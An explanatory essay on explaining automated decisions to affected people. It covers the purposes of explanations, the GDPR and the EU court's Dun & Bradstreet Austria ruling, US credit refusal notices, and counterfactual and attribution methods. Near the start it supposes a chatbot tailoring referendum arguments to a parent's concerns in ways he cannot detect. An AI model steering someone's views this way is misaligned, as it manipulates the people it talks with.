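# Should AI systems explain to people why they were selected, shown or persuaded?

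## What an explanation to the affected person is meant to do

Companies and public bodies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Other software picks the advertisements and videos each person sees, and chatbots can now argue with people about what to buy or how to vote. People often cannot tell why a system treated them as it did. Lawmakers, platforms and researchers have responded with explanations, which tell the affected person the reasons for the outcome. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), European law gives people a claim to an explanation for some automated decisions, while the United States requires one only in some fields, such as credit.

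In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in the United States. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down, and none told him why. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses his case in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) to argue that institutions owe people reasons.

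A woman who sees job advertisements when she searches on Google cannot know that a man might have seen better-paid jobs. Datta and colleagues found that pattern in a 2015 study, which Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford cite in *Seeing without knowing*. Datta's team also judged the tools Google offered for understanding its advertising to be opaque and unhelpful.

Suppose a man spends an evening arguing with a chatbot about a local referendum and changes sides. Early on he mentioned his children, and most of the chatbot's later arguments were about schools. They may have been good arguments or simply the ones most likely to move a parent, and he cannot tell which from the conversation.

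Behm wants a job, or at least a fair hearing. The woman may only want to see the other advertisements. It is less obvious what an explanation could do for the man with the chatbot, since nobody has refused him anything.

### Who the explanation is for

All three are affected persons, meaning people a system decides about, shows something to or tries to persuade. The term describes a role, so the man with the chatbot can be both its user and an affected person. He is an affected person because the chatbot tried to change his opinions.

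People other than the affected person also want explanations of the same systems. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts a list of five audiences for explainable AI (XAI) research: users, developers, affected parties, regulators and deployers (the organisations that put a system into use). *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that their interests partly compete. An auditor needs an explanation formal enough to hold a company to, a manager needs customers to trust the product, and a lay person needs a simple explanation.

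*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) traces the field of explainability to developers' need to understand their systems so that they could repair and improve them. Explanations for lay people came later. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study in which lay people asked their own questions about AI systems, starts from the complaint that current explanations rarely meet their needs.

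The audience also affects what an explanation should contain. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), distinguish model-centric explanations, which describe a system as a whole, from subject-centric ones, which describe how it behaves around one person's case. Behm would have started with an explanation of his own case, but a regulator looking for discrimination needs one of the whole system, because a pattern across thousands of applicants does not show in a single refusal.

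### Seven purposes and how to measure them

An explanation to the affected person can serve at least seven purposes. Success at one is poor evidence of success at another, so each needs to be measured separately.

| Purpose | What a measurement would have to show |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Recipients predict what the system would do in a changed case better than people who got no explanation |
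| Correcting an error | People with a mistake in their records find it, and get it fixed, more often |
| Contesting the outcome | More wrong decisions end in reversal; a rise in appeals alone is not enough |
| Changing one's behaviour | People who act on the explanation get a better result next time, at a cost they can bear |
| Resisting influence | Recipients give less weight to weak or manipulative messages and still accept good ones |
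| Disciplining the decider | Decisions improve once the decider must give reasons, even for people who never read them |
| Winning trust | Trust rises where the system deserves it and falls where it does not |

Contesting a loan refusal is easy to confuse with changing one's behaviour to qualify, because both can end with the person getting the loan. But advice on what to change, which researchers call recourse, treats the refusal as correct, whereas a person contests a refusal because it may be wrong.

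*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) makes the second idea precise. Suppose a bank lends only to people whose chance of repaying exceeds some threshold τ. The bank wants to know y, whether this applicant will repay, but it can't, so by its own standards it should use p(x), the true probability of repayment given the applicant's true details x. It has only p̂(x̃), a model's estimate from the details on file, which may contain mistakes. A refusal is open to challenge if the applicant would have repaid, or if p(x) is above τ but p̂(x̃) is below it.

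Standard explanations describe how the model behaves, which limits their use in a dispute. An applicant might learn that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. This looks absurd and suggests that the model errs on cases similar to hers, but it does not establish that the model got her case wrong. Freiesleben and his co-authors name three kinds of evidence that should make the bank reconsider: false data on file, equally good models that make different predictions about her, and overlooked facts that settle her case.

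Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask only that an explanation contain enough information to trigger a review of a decision, not enough to overturn it. Even with this lower standard, one explanation will seldom serve both contestation and recourse, because useful advice concerns things a person can change, such as work experience, while grounds for complaint often lie in things they can't, such as race or age.

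The purpose lawyers know best is to discipline the decision-maker. A judge who must write down reasons has an incentive to decide more carefully. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that this effect largely disappears when a machine decides, because having to explain itself puts no pressure on a model. That seems right, but explanations could still put pressure on the company using the model. Managers may reconsider a personality test if they know that thousands of rejected applicants will be told it was the reason.

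Resisting influence differs from the other purposes because there is no decision to reverse. An explanation would have to reach the man with the chatbot early enough, and be specific enough, to change how he weighed the next argument. The test also has to include good arguments, because a notice that makes people disbelieve everything has not helped them.

### Trust and false reassurance

Trust is the easiest of these outcomes to measure with a questionnaire. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. That may be reason enough for a company to offer explanations, but the value of the extra trust to the affected person depends on whether the system is trustworthy.

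Suppose one lender wrongly refuses 2 applicants in every 100 and another wrongly refuses 20. All of them would normally appeal and win. Both lenders then attach a polite explanation to their refusals, and half of the wrongly refused applicants decide not to appeal. As a result, 1 applicant in 100 at the first lender and 10 in 100 at the second miss out on a loan they would have received. A survey could still show the same increase in trust at both lenders.

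An explanation falsely reassures people when it raises their trust or acceptance without giving them good reason for it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not weigh its content. When the AI made wrong predictions, participants did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. Unlike Behm, those participants were using an AI's advice to make their own judgments, so the size of the effect may not be the same for people facing a refusal.

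A better measure is calibration, or how closely people's trust in a system matches its performance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a preregistered study of AI analysis of skin lesions, tested whether lay users' trust followed objective indicators of the system's trustworthiness.

### Faithful, complete and placebic explanations

A faithful explanation names the factors that caused the outcome. If software screened Behm out because of his test score, "your personality test result was too low" would have been a faithful explanation, but "we had many strong applicants" would not, even if it was true.

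A complete explanation includes every factor that mattered. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government program that averaged a welfare claimant's yearly income over the year's fortnights and issued a debt notice if the average looked too high for the benefits paid. A notice stating that rule and the claimant's figures would have been complete, and it would have exposed the flaw in averaging, since people in seasonal work have fortnights with no income. Few machine-learning models can be explained completely in such a short notice.

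An explanation can be faithful and still leave out what the person most needs to know. Huang and Grote imagine an employer that rejects an applicant, Kenji, but would have hired him if he either had one more year of experience or were white. The employer could mention only the experience and still be telling the truth. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call it "explanation hacking" when a decision-maker picks the true explanation that suits it from among several.

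Checking completeness can also take many tests. A model might pass a test for race and a test for sex and still reject someone it would have accepted as a white man. If a decider is forbidden to use n characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which means three for race and sex and 1,023 for ten characteristics.

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but carries no information. Psychologists use such explanations in experiments to find out how much of an explanation's effect comes from its form alone. "A computer made the decision" is close to placebic. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, coded the explanations in 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and counted that sentence as no explanation. Stewart rated a bare "your score was 42", with no threshold or factors, about as low.

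### The argument that people are owed reasons

Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation, against human bureaucracies as much as against algorithms. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A demand on decision-makers amounts to a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and comes at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
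2. People have such an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around those rules and get mistakes put right.
3. The interest is weighty wherever an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it.
4. Opaque rules and opaque algorithms threaten it.
5. Explanations protect it better than other information does, at a tolerable cost.

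Most of the dispute concerns the last step. Behm never got an explanation, but his father used one piece of evidence, the "red" score, to file a discrimination complaint with the federal employment regulator. Vredenburgh argues that such evidence is often not enough. Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and someone without such a father would probably not have seen that the score was objectionable, because lay people rarely know why an institution treats a given fact as relevant. Vredenburgh therefore asks for the rule and the reasons for it. She adds general information about what tends to cause the desired result, to help people plan.

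A simple explanation may miss what matters, a detailed one is useless to most people, and tailoring one to each recipient would be too expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level account of the rules and providing free experts to interpret it, much as caseworkers do for welfare claimants. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices that read "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call.

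She also limits the right to cases where the stakes are not low. This probably excludes most single advertisements, but a hidden pattern in who sees ads for well-paid jobs matters more. False explanations are useless or harmful, and a true one cannot restore a benefit if the person has no way to appeal. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can provide the kind of reasons people want, and would judge the systems by their outcomes.

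### The argument that explanations burden the people who get them

Edwards and Veale begin with what people who complain about algorithms want, which is often to have the outcome reversed. Mario Costeja González, for example, took Google to the European Union's highest court over a search result that linked his name to a debt he had long since repaid. He wanted the link removed and apparently had no interest in why Google ranked it so high.

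Edwards and Veale also argue that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use even a good explanation. They compare this to online privacy, where people tick a box under terms they have not read and the law treats this as consent. They fear a similar "transparency fallacy", which they describe in a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2017), as "an illusion of remedy". They add that algorithms typically do harm through how they sort groups, while data protection law gives rights to individuals. They would put the effort into building better systems from the start, and into regulators and civil society groups with the power to inspect a whole system. But they accept that an explanation may help someone overturn a refusal of credit, bail or welfare.

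Ananny and Crawford challenge a more basic assumption, that seeing inside a system gives people the knowledge to control it. They list ten limits to this ideal. Among these, disclosure changes little when the party it exposes can withstand the shame, as the data-broker industry has done. It can also hide important facts among unimportant ones, and it leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, as if they were well-informed shoppers comparing products. Ananny and Crawford propose examining the people and institutions around the code as well as the code itself. Their argument is conceptual and historical, illustrated with cases, and it concerns transparency in general more than a two-line notice to one person. It gives reasons to expect such notices to fail but doesn't measure how often they do. *Transparent to whom* makes the related point that algorithms are not held accountable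 unless they have a critical audience.

The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since Vredenburgh also wants experts and a working appeals process. They disagree about how much an explanation is worth without these, and about whether individual rights or outside inspection should come first.

Among Stewart's resolved legal cases, claimants who obtained at least partial evidence of how the system behaved won 101 of 109, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart coded the cases alone and warns that selection almost certainly explains much of the gap, because people with strong cases are more likely to get evidence and to reach a court. Six of the eight losses among claimants with evidence were suits against online platforms. In each, the claimant had full access to evidence about the algorithm but lost because a US statute, Section 230, shielded the platform from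 liability.

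## The European right to an explanation and the refused phone contract

A woman in Austria, whom the court papers call only CK, spent years trying to get evidence of this kind. A mobile phone operator had refused to let her sign or renew a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. Her case led the European Union's highest court to decide whether EU law contains a right to an explanation.

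CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht), arguing that a trade secret freed it from telling her more than it already had. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her carried equal weight. On 23 October 2019 the court found that this information did not let CK understand how the company had arrived at the score. It gave the company two weeks to explain the logic or properly justify why it could not.

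The company sent her nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna, which enforces such rulings, to make it comply, and the city refused because it thought the company had already told her enough. She then went to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court. The judges there held that the city had no power to second-guess a final ruling, but they had a difficulty of their own. To enforce the order they had to specify what the company must do, and "meaningful information" left that open. They appointed a university professor as an expert, who thought CK needed at least:

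- the personal data that went into her score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced it
- the value the company gave her on each factor
- the ranges within which different data earn the same value, such as a span of ages that all count alike

He also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated using the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check its answer.

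According to the company, CK's credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her a €10 contract because of the company's own rating. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien thought it highly likely that the company's account was untrue. If so, the explanation CK received lacked detail and misrepresented how she had been rated, and the only sign of this was the refusal itself. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required.

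### Articles 13 to 15 and 22 of the GDPR

The relevant law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. It places duties on the "controller", meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data.

Article 13 lists what a controller must tell people when it collects data from them, and Article 14 does the same for data it gets elsewhere, as credit agencies mostly do. Article 15 lets people ask for information at any later time. All three require the controller to disclose whether it uses automated decision-making and, "at least in those cases, meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. CK relied on the version in Article 15(1)(h).

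Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It gives people a right not to be subject to them. A controller may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve every score. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes guidelines in which the European data protection authorities ask for meaningful human involvement, "not a token review".

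None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It appears only in recital 71 in the regulation's preamble, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves.

This gap started an argument among scholars before the GDPR applied. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) stated their position on the GDPR in their title, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explanations of how a system works from explanations of a particular decision. A controller must give the notices under Articles 13 and 14 when it obtains the data, before there is a decision to explain, so those notices can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words, and Wachter and her co-authors read it the same way. They also pointed out that the European Parliament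 had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the legislators left it in the preamble.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the information has to be meaningful to the person who gets it and should help them use their other rights, including the right to contest. On their reading, Articles 13 to 15 do provide a right to an explanation, whatever one calls it. They also doubted that explaining a system in general can be separated so neatly from explaining a particular decision, since someone who fully understood the system and had a person's data could often work out that person's result.

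CK might have learned from a general description that the company looks at payment history, age and address, but she would still not have known which of them led to the refusal.

### SCHUFA and the missing decision-maker

Credit scoring also raised a problem that the scholars' dispute did not address. A bank would tell a refused customer that the credit agency had calculated the score and that the bank could not explain it. The agency would answer that it did not have to explain the logic, because it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. Blasek (2025) describes this pattern in Germany, where customers ended up with general information from the agency's privacy notice. Germany's highest civil court had made matters worse for them in 2014 by ruling, under an older law, that the score formula and its weights were trade secrets.

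In December 2022 the Court of Justice paused CK's case until it had ruled on SCHUFA, the dominant German credit agency, which it did on 7 December 2023. The Court held that an agency that calculates a score is itself making an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Without this rule, agencies and their clients could divide the work so that nobody owed the customer an explanation.

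The SCHUFA judgment settled who must give an explanation, but the Court still had to decide in CK's case what must be explained. In January 2024, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien told the Court that it still wanted its questions answered.

### What the Court requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced for them. Its main argument was that the right exists to help people use Article 22, which lets them express a view on a decision and contest it. They cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons. This is close to the position of Selbst and Powles, and it largely rules out the claim that the GDPR covers only general descriptions.

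The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The controller must provide this explanation even if its system is complex.

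The Court also held that a company does not meet its duty by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. This ruling goes against much of what the Vienna expert had asked for.

The Court instead suggested a counterfactual explanation. It said that in a case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. For example, she might be told, "With the same payment record and two more years at your current address, your score would have been high enough." A judge may accept such an explanation, but the Court did not require every company to supply one. The next section covers how to compute these statements.

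The short form of explanation is harder to check. The expert's formula and list of other people's scores would have let CK, or someone helping her, recalculate her result and catch a false answer. The Vienna judges had asked whether she must be able to do this, and warned that the right would be useless if companies could send incorrect information unnoticed. The Court ruled that CK may see her own data, including the credit profile that went to the phone operator, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between that profile and the good score it reported to her. But it did not require an explanation that she could verify by herself. The law therefore requires a faithful explanation, but the recipient depends largely on others to find out whether she has received one. A true counterfactual can also be selective, as in Huang and Grote's example of Kenji.

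Those others are the data protection authorities and the courts. The Court ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access wherever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. Under the GDPR's preamble, protecting secrets should also not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

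### How authorities and courts have applied the ruling

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association within two weeks. It said that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, that answers must address the individual's own case, and that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

It is less clear whether people can demand the weights. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, concludes that consumers still have no direct claim to them and must hope that an authority or court releases them. Two months after the judgment, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Germany, went further and held that a credit agency must explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that the agency's trade secrets did not justify withholding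 this. The court also accepted that a person can claim damages for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque scoring causes.

The first well-publicised Austrian order came on 28 May 2025, in a separate case from CK's, brought by a man who had asked for his data in 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the Federal Administrative Court gave the credit agency four weeks to explain its logic and to state more precisely what it used his data for. The agency is not named, but it was probably the one in CK's case, because it went through a merger on 29 September 2021, the same day that, according to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, CK's credit agency merged with another company.

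This second case shows more clearly what such agencies can explain when pressed. At first the agency denied making any automated decisions. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's decision *W108 2230691-1* (2024), which paused the case to wait for CK's, summarises what the agency later told the judges. It had given clients a rating of 2.02 for the man. People with a clean payment record received ratings between 1 and 3, and socio-demographic data determined where in that range they fell. Income, payment behaviour and line of business counted most. The agency gave young people worse ratings because it assumed they were more likely to default. It treated all further details as a trade secret.

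That account is a few lines long and contains no formula, but readers can already use it. A 22-year-old with a clean record would learn that the agency marks her down for her age. She cannot change her age, but she might well want to dispute its use. The account still would not tell her how much her age mattered in her own case, which the new standard requires. PPC Land also reports that the agency had not shown which specific information deserved protection as a secret, despite repeated requests from the court.

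On 11 June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court narrowed who can use the right (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments. The man later asked the credit agency to explain the logic, and the lower court sided with him because the score could have played a decisive part in how the company treated him. The agency objected that it should not owe an explanation just because it "somehow, somewhere, at some time perhaps" had contributed to a decision. The higher court agreed and annulled the ruling because the lower court had never established that anyone made a concrete automated decision about the man, or what effect it had on him.

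This follows from the wording of Article 15, which ties the right to information about the logic to decisions under Article 22. It also creates a problem for people who don't know that a decision was made about them. CK knew that an operator had refused her. But if an online shop merely stops offering a customer payment by invoice, the customer receives no refusal and may need the explanation to find out that there was a decision.

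### Two newer rights

Two other EU laws now give people a right to an explanation without the GDPR's condition that software must have decided alone. One is the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states implement through national law and which has applied since 20 November 2026. The other is the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which provides its own right in Article 86.

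| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone subject to an automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A consumer seeking credit, if the lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data | Anyone facing a decision with such effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
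| Does it apply if a human decides with the software's help? | Only if the human draws strongly on the software's result | Yes | Yes, if the decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk AI system |
| Who must answer | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The deployer of the AI system |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
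| What the person can do next | Ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, under Article 22(3) | Express a view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision | Article 86 adds no review procedure |

The directive is probably the most useful of the three for a refused borrower. She deals with the lender, who can change the outcome, and she can ask for an explanation and a review of the decision together. The lender must also tell her if it used automated processing. But the directive would probably not have helped CK, because it excludes service contracts that a customer pays for in instalments while the service lasts. A phone contract would therefore fall outside it unless the contract also financed a handset.

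Article 86 covers more than credit. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes hiring, education, access to public benefits and credit scoring. A rejected job applicant could use Article 86 even if a manager made the final choice. However, the article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. It also requires the deployer to explain the "role" of the AI system, which a deployer might try to satisfy with a sentence such as "the system ranked the applications and a manager reviewed the top twenty". That would describe the procedure accurately without explaining the applicant's ranking, although she could cite the "main elements" requirement and ask for more.

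### The Digital Omnibus and the British change

The start date of Article 86 has become uncertain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The changes to the AI Act were in a separate bill from those to the GDPR, and they became law in 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that this law moved the deadline for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and that systems built into products as safety components have until August 2028. Raposo thinks the EU has mostly just given itself more time.

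The Commission's proposal created the delay by postponing the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter, whose original start date was 2 August 2026, so people have arguably been able to use it since then. The counter-argument is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision classifying the Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed chapter. A rejected applicant therefore cannot safely rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

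The GDPR part is still a proposal. Article 22 now opens with a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The proposal would replace this with a list of the conditions under which companies may make such decisions, which would still be contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The biggest change is that a company could call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under the current guidelines, the company has to consider whether a less intrusive method would do. The Commission would keep the safeguards and the duty to explain the logic, so CK's right would survive, but she would find it harder to argue that the operator should never have left the decision to software. The proposal would also let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might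 use that against someone who wants the logic of a score mainly as evidence for a lawsuit.

Britain has already gone further. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Rijo explains that companies may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, unless they use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result, which gives them a decent basis for a complaint. But British courts do not have to follow rulings that the Court of Justice made after Brexit, so someone in CK's position in Britain could cite the February 2025 judgment but could not rely on it.

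### What CK gained

The judgment could not give CK a phone contract, because the operator, the only company able to offer her one, was not a party to the case and the Court of Justice does not decide the underlying dispute. It sent its answers back to the judges in Vienna, who still had to enforce the 2019 order. No published ruling seems to show what the credit-scoring company has told her since. She had won the right to an explanation more than five years before the Court defined it, and by then knowing why an operator once refused her was presumably of little practical use to her.

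The complainant in the other Austrian case waited almost six and a half years after his complaint for the order of May 2025, partly because the data protection authority missed its six-month deadline to decide. He had a lawyer, and the agency had rated him well.

Another complainant got a more tangible result under Article 22 itself. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, describes a complaint that the privacy group noyb initiated against the credit agency KSV1870. In September 2025, the Austrian authority prohibited the agency from calculating and passing on the person's scores for use in automated decisions without consent. The ban stops the practice for that one person, whether or not they ever understand the score.

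CK's case helped other people far more than it helped her. Every credit agency in the EU now has to be ready to explain individual scores, and may have to justify its secrecy to a judge. This might make agencies more careful even if few customers ask for an explanation, but we don't know whether it has. Nobody appears to publish figures on how many people request the logic of an automated decision, how many get a usable answer, or how many then change the outcome. Court rulings are a poor substitute for these figures because they involve only the few people willing to spend years disputing a score.

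## What a refused loan applicant learns from the reasons given

American lenders have had to give people reasons for refusing them credit since the 1970s, decades before the GDPR. Ordinary applicants get these reasons without having to go to court as CK did, so credit is a good place to look for evidence of what explanations do for the people who receive them.

### The American refusal notice

The duty comes from two federal laws. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs the files that credit bureaus keep on people, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. In 1976 Congress amended the second act to require lenders to give reasons, partly to make discrimination harder to hide and partly so that applicants could correct mistakes or learn how to qualify. Regulation B sets out the details and covers commercial as well as personal credit, according to BankersOnline's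 *Part 1002*. The new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over writing the regulation from the Federal Reserve in July 2011, according to its *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the main ones. *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion on a forum for bankers, quotes the passage that bars a lender from merely citing its internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

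Regulation B includes a sample notice, which CustomsMobile reproduces as it stood in August 2026. The lender ticks reasons on a list that includes "Bankruptcy" and "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report" and has a line for other reasons. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report. Since 2011, lenders have also had to disclose any credit score they used, according to RegAlert's summary of the rules.

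The sample notice also states that the bureau "played no part in our decision" and cannot supply the reasons. German banks used to do roughly the reverse, sending customers to the credit agency for an answer. An American applicant at least knows whom to ask, since the lender must give her the reasons and the bureau must give her the file.

The official interpretation of Regulation B advises US lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. But they must disclose the actual reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

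In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders using machine learning cannot excuse a vague notice by saying their model is too complex to explain. In 2023 it warned them in another circular not to tick the nearest box on the sample form when the real reason was something else. Circulars only interpret the law, and the bureau can withdraw them without changing it. The duty to give specific reasons is in the regulation itself, which has no exception for complex algorithms, so a lender with an opaque model has to find out why it refused someone even if the circulars are withdrawn.

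### One refusal explained in three ways

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 370 points on this formula:

score = 300 + 2 × income in thousands of dollars + 20 × years at current address − 60 × missed payments

Dana earns $30,000, has lived at her address for one year and has one missed payment on file. She scores 300 + 60 + 20 − 60 = 320, which is 50 points too few. The lender's average applicant scores 470.

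| | Dana | Average applicant | Effect on Dana's score compared with the average | What would be enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $30,000 | $45,000 | −30 | $55,000 |
| Years at address | 1 | 4 | −60 | 3.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −60 | 0 |

On the American form, the lender could tick the boxes for insufficient income, length of residence and delinquent credit obligations. Dana would learn which facts counted against her, but not how much each one mattered or what would have been good enough.

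A counterfactual explanation would give the applicant a target from the last column, such as "you would have got the loan with an income of $55,000". A feature attribution would give her the second-to-last column, which accounts for the 150-point difference between her and the average applicant.

All of these explanations are faithful, but they could lead Dana to different decisions. The income target might make her look for a better-paid job. The attribution might make her think income hardly matters, because it accounts for only 30 of the 150 points, even though a higher income alone could have got her the loan.

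### Finding the nearest change

Counterfactual explanations became popular through *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. They proposed looking for the smallest change to a person's data that would change the outcome. Let x be Dana's data, x′ an altered version, f the model's score, τ the pass mark and d a measure of the distance between two sets of data. The explanation is then the solution to this problem:

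minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ τ

A program can solve this approximately by feeding altered applications to the model and checking how the score changes. It doesn't need to know how the model works inside, so the method costs lenders little and works with almost any model. The results are also easy to understand. Huang and Grote cite psychological research suggesting that children learn, sometime between the ages of five and twelve, to reason about how the past could have gone differently.

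Choosing d is difficult because no obvious number of dollars equals a year at the same address. Wachter and her co-authors divide each change by a measure of how widely that feature varies among people. Suppose the typical spread is $10,000 for income, two years for time at an address and one missed payment for payment history. Dana would need $25,000 more income (a distance of 2.5) or two and a half more years at her address (a distance of 1.25). Removing the missed payment is a distance of only 1, so the lender would tell her about that.

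Now suppose the lender's customers have more varied incomes, with a typical spread of $30,000. The extra income becomes a distance of about 0.83, and the lender would tell Dana to earn more, even though neither Dana nor the scoring formula has changed.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, point out this dependence on the distance measure and warn that counterfactual methods also depend on assumptions about which features can change independently. For example, Dana might move to another city for a job that pays $55,000. Her years at her current address would fall to zero, and she would score 300 + 110 + 0 − 60 = 350, which is too low to get the loan even though she did what the lender told her.

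A lender could avoid some of this by offering several counterfactuals and letting Dana pick the one that suits her. DiCE, a well-known program, generates varied sets of them. But its search starts from random points, so it can return different counterfactuals each time. Sovrano and colleagues gave it 1 out of 5 for stability, meaning that small changes in a person's data can produce quite different explanations. Their scores are expert judgements based on the literature, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often a borrower would notice the problem.

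The advice may also go out of date. If Dana waits two and a half years, she will reach 370, but by then the lender may have raised the pass mark to 390 or replaced the formula. It may have a good reason to do so. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, advice to a refused applicant should make her more likely to repay the loan as well as to get it. Staying at the same address may raise Dana's score without improving her finances. If many applicants stay put just to qualify, time at an address will stop predicting who repays, and the lender will probably give it less weight.

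*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes adding a card to each explanation to help people interpret it, and works out an example for counterfactuals in loan decisions, with mathematical guarantees. A useful card for Dana could include which other facts have to stay the same and how long the lender will honour the target, since without such a promise the target only describes the model that refused her.

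### Dividing up the score

Attribution is simple arithmetic for Dana's lender. Her income is 15 thousand below average and each thousand is worth 2 points, so her income accounts for −30 points. In most machine-learning models, however, the effect of one input depends on the others, so there is no single obvious way to divide the score among them.

SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, borrows a solution from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for the share of input j:

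φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

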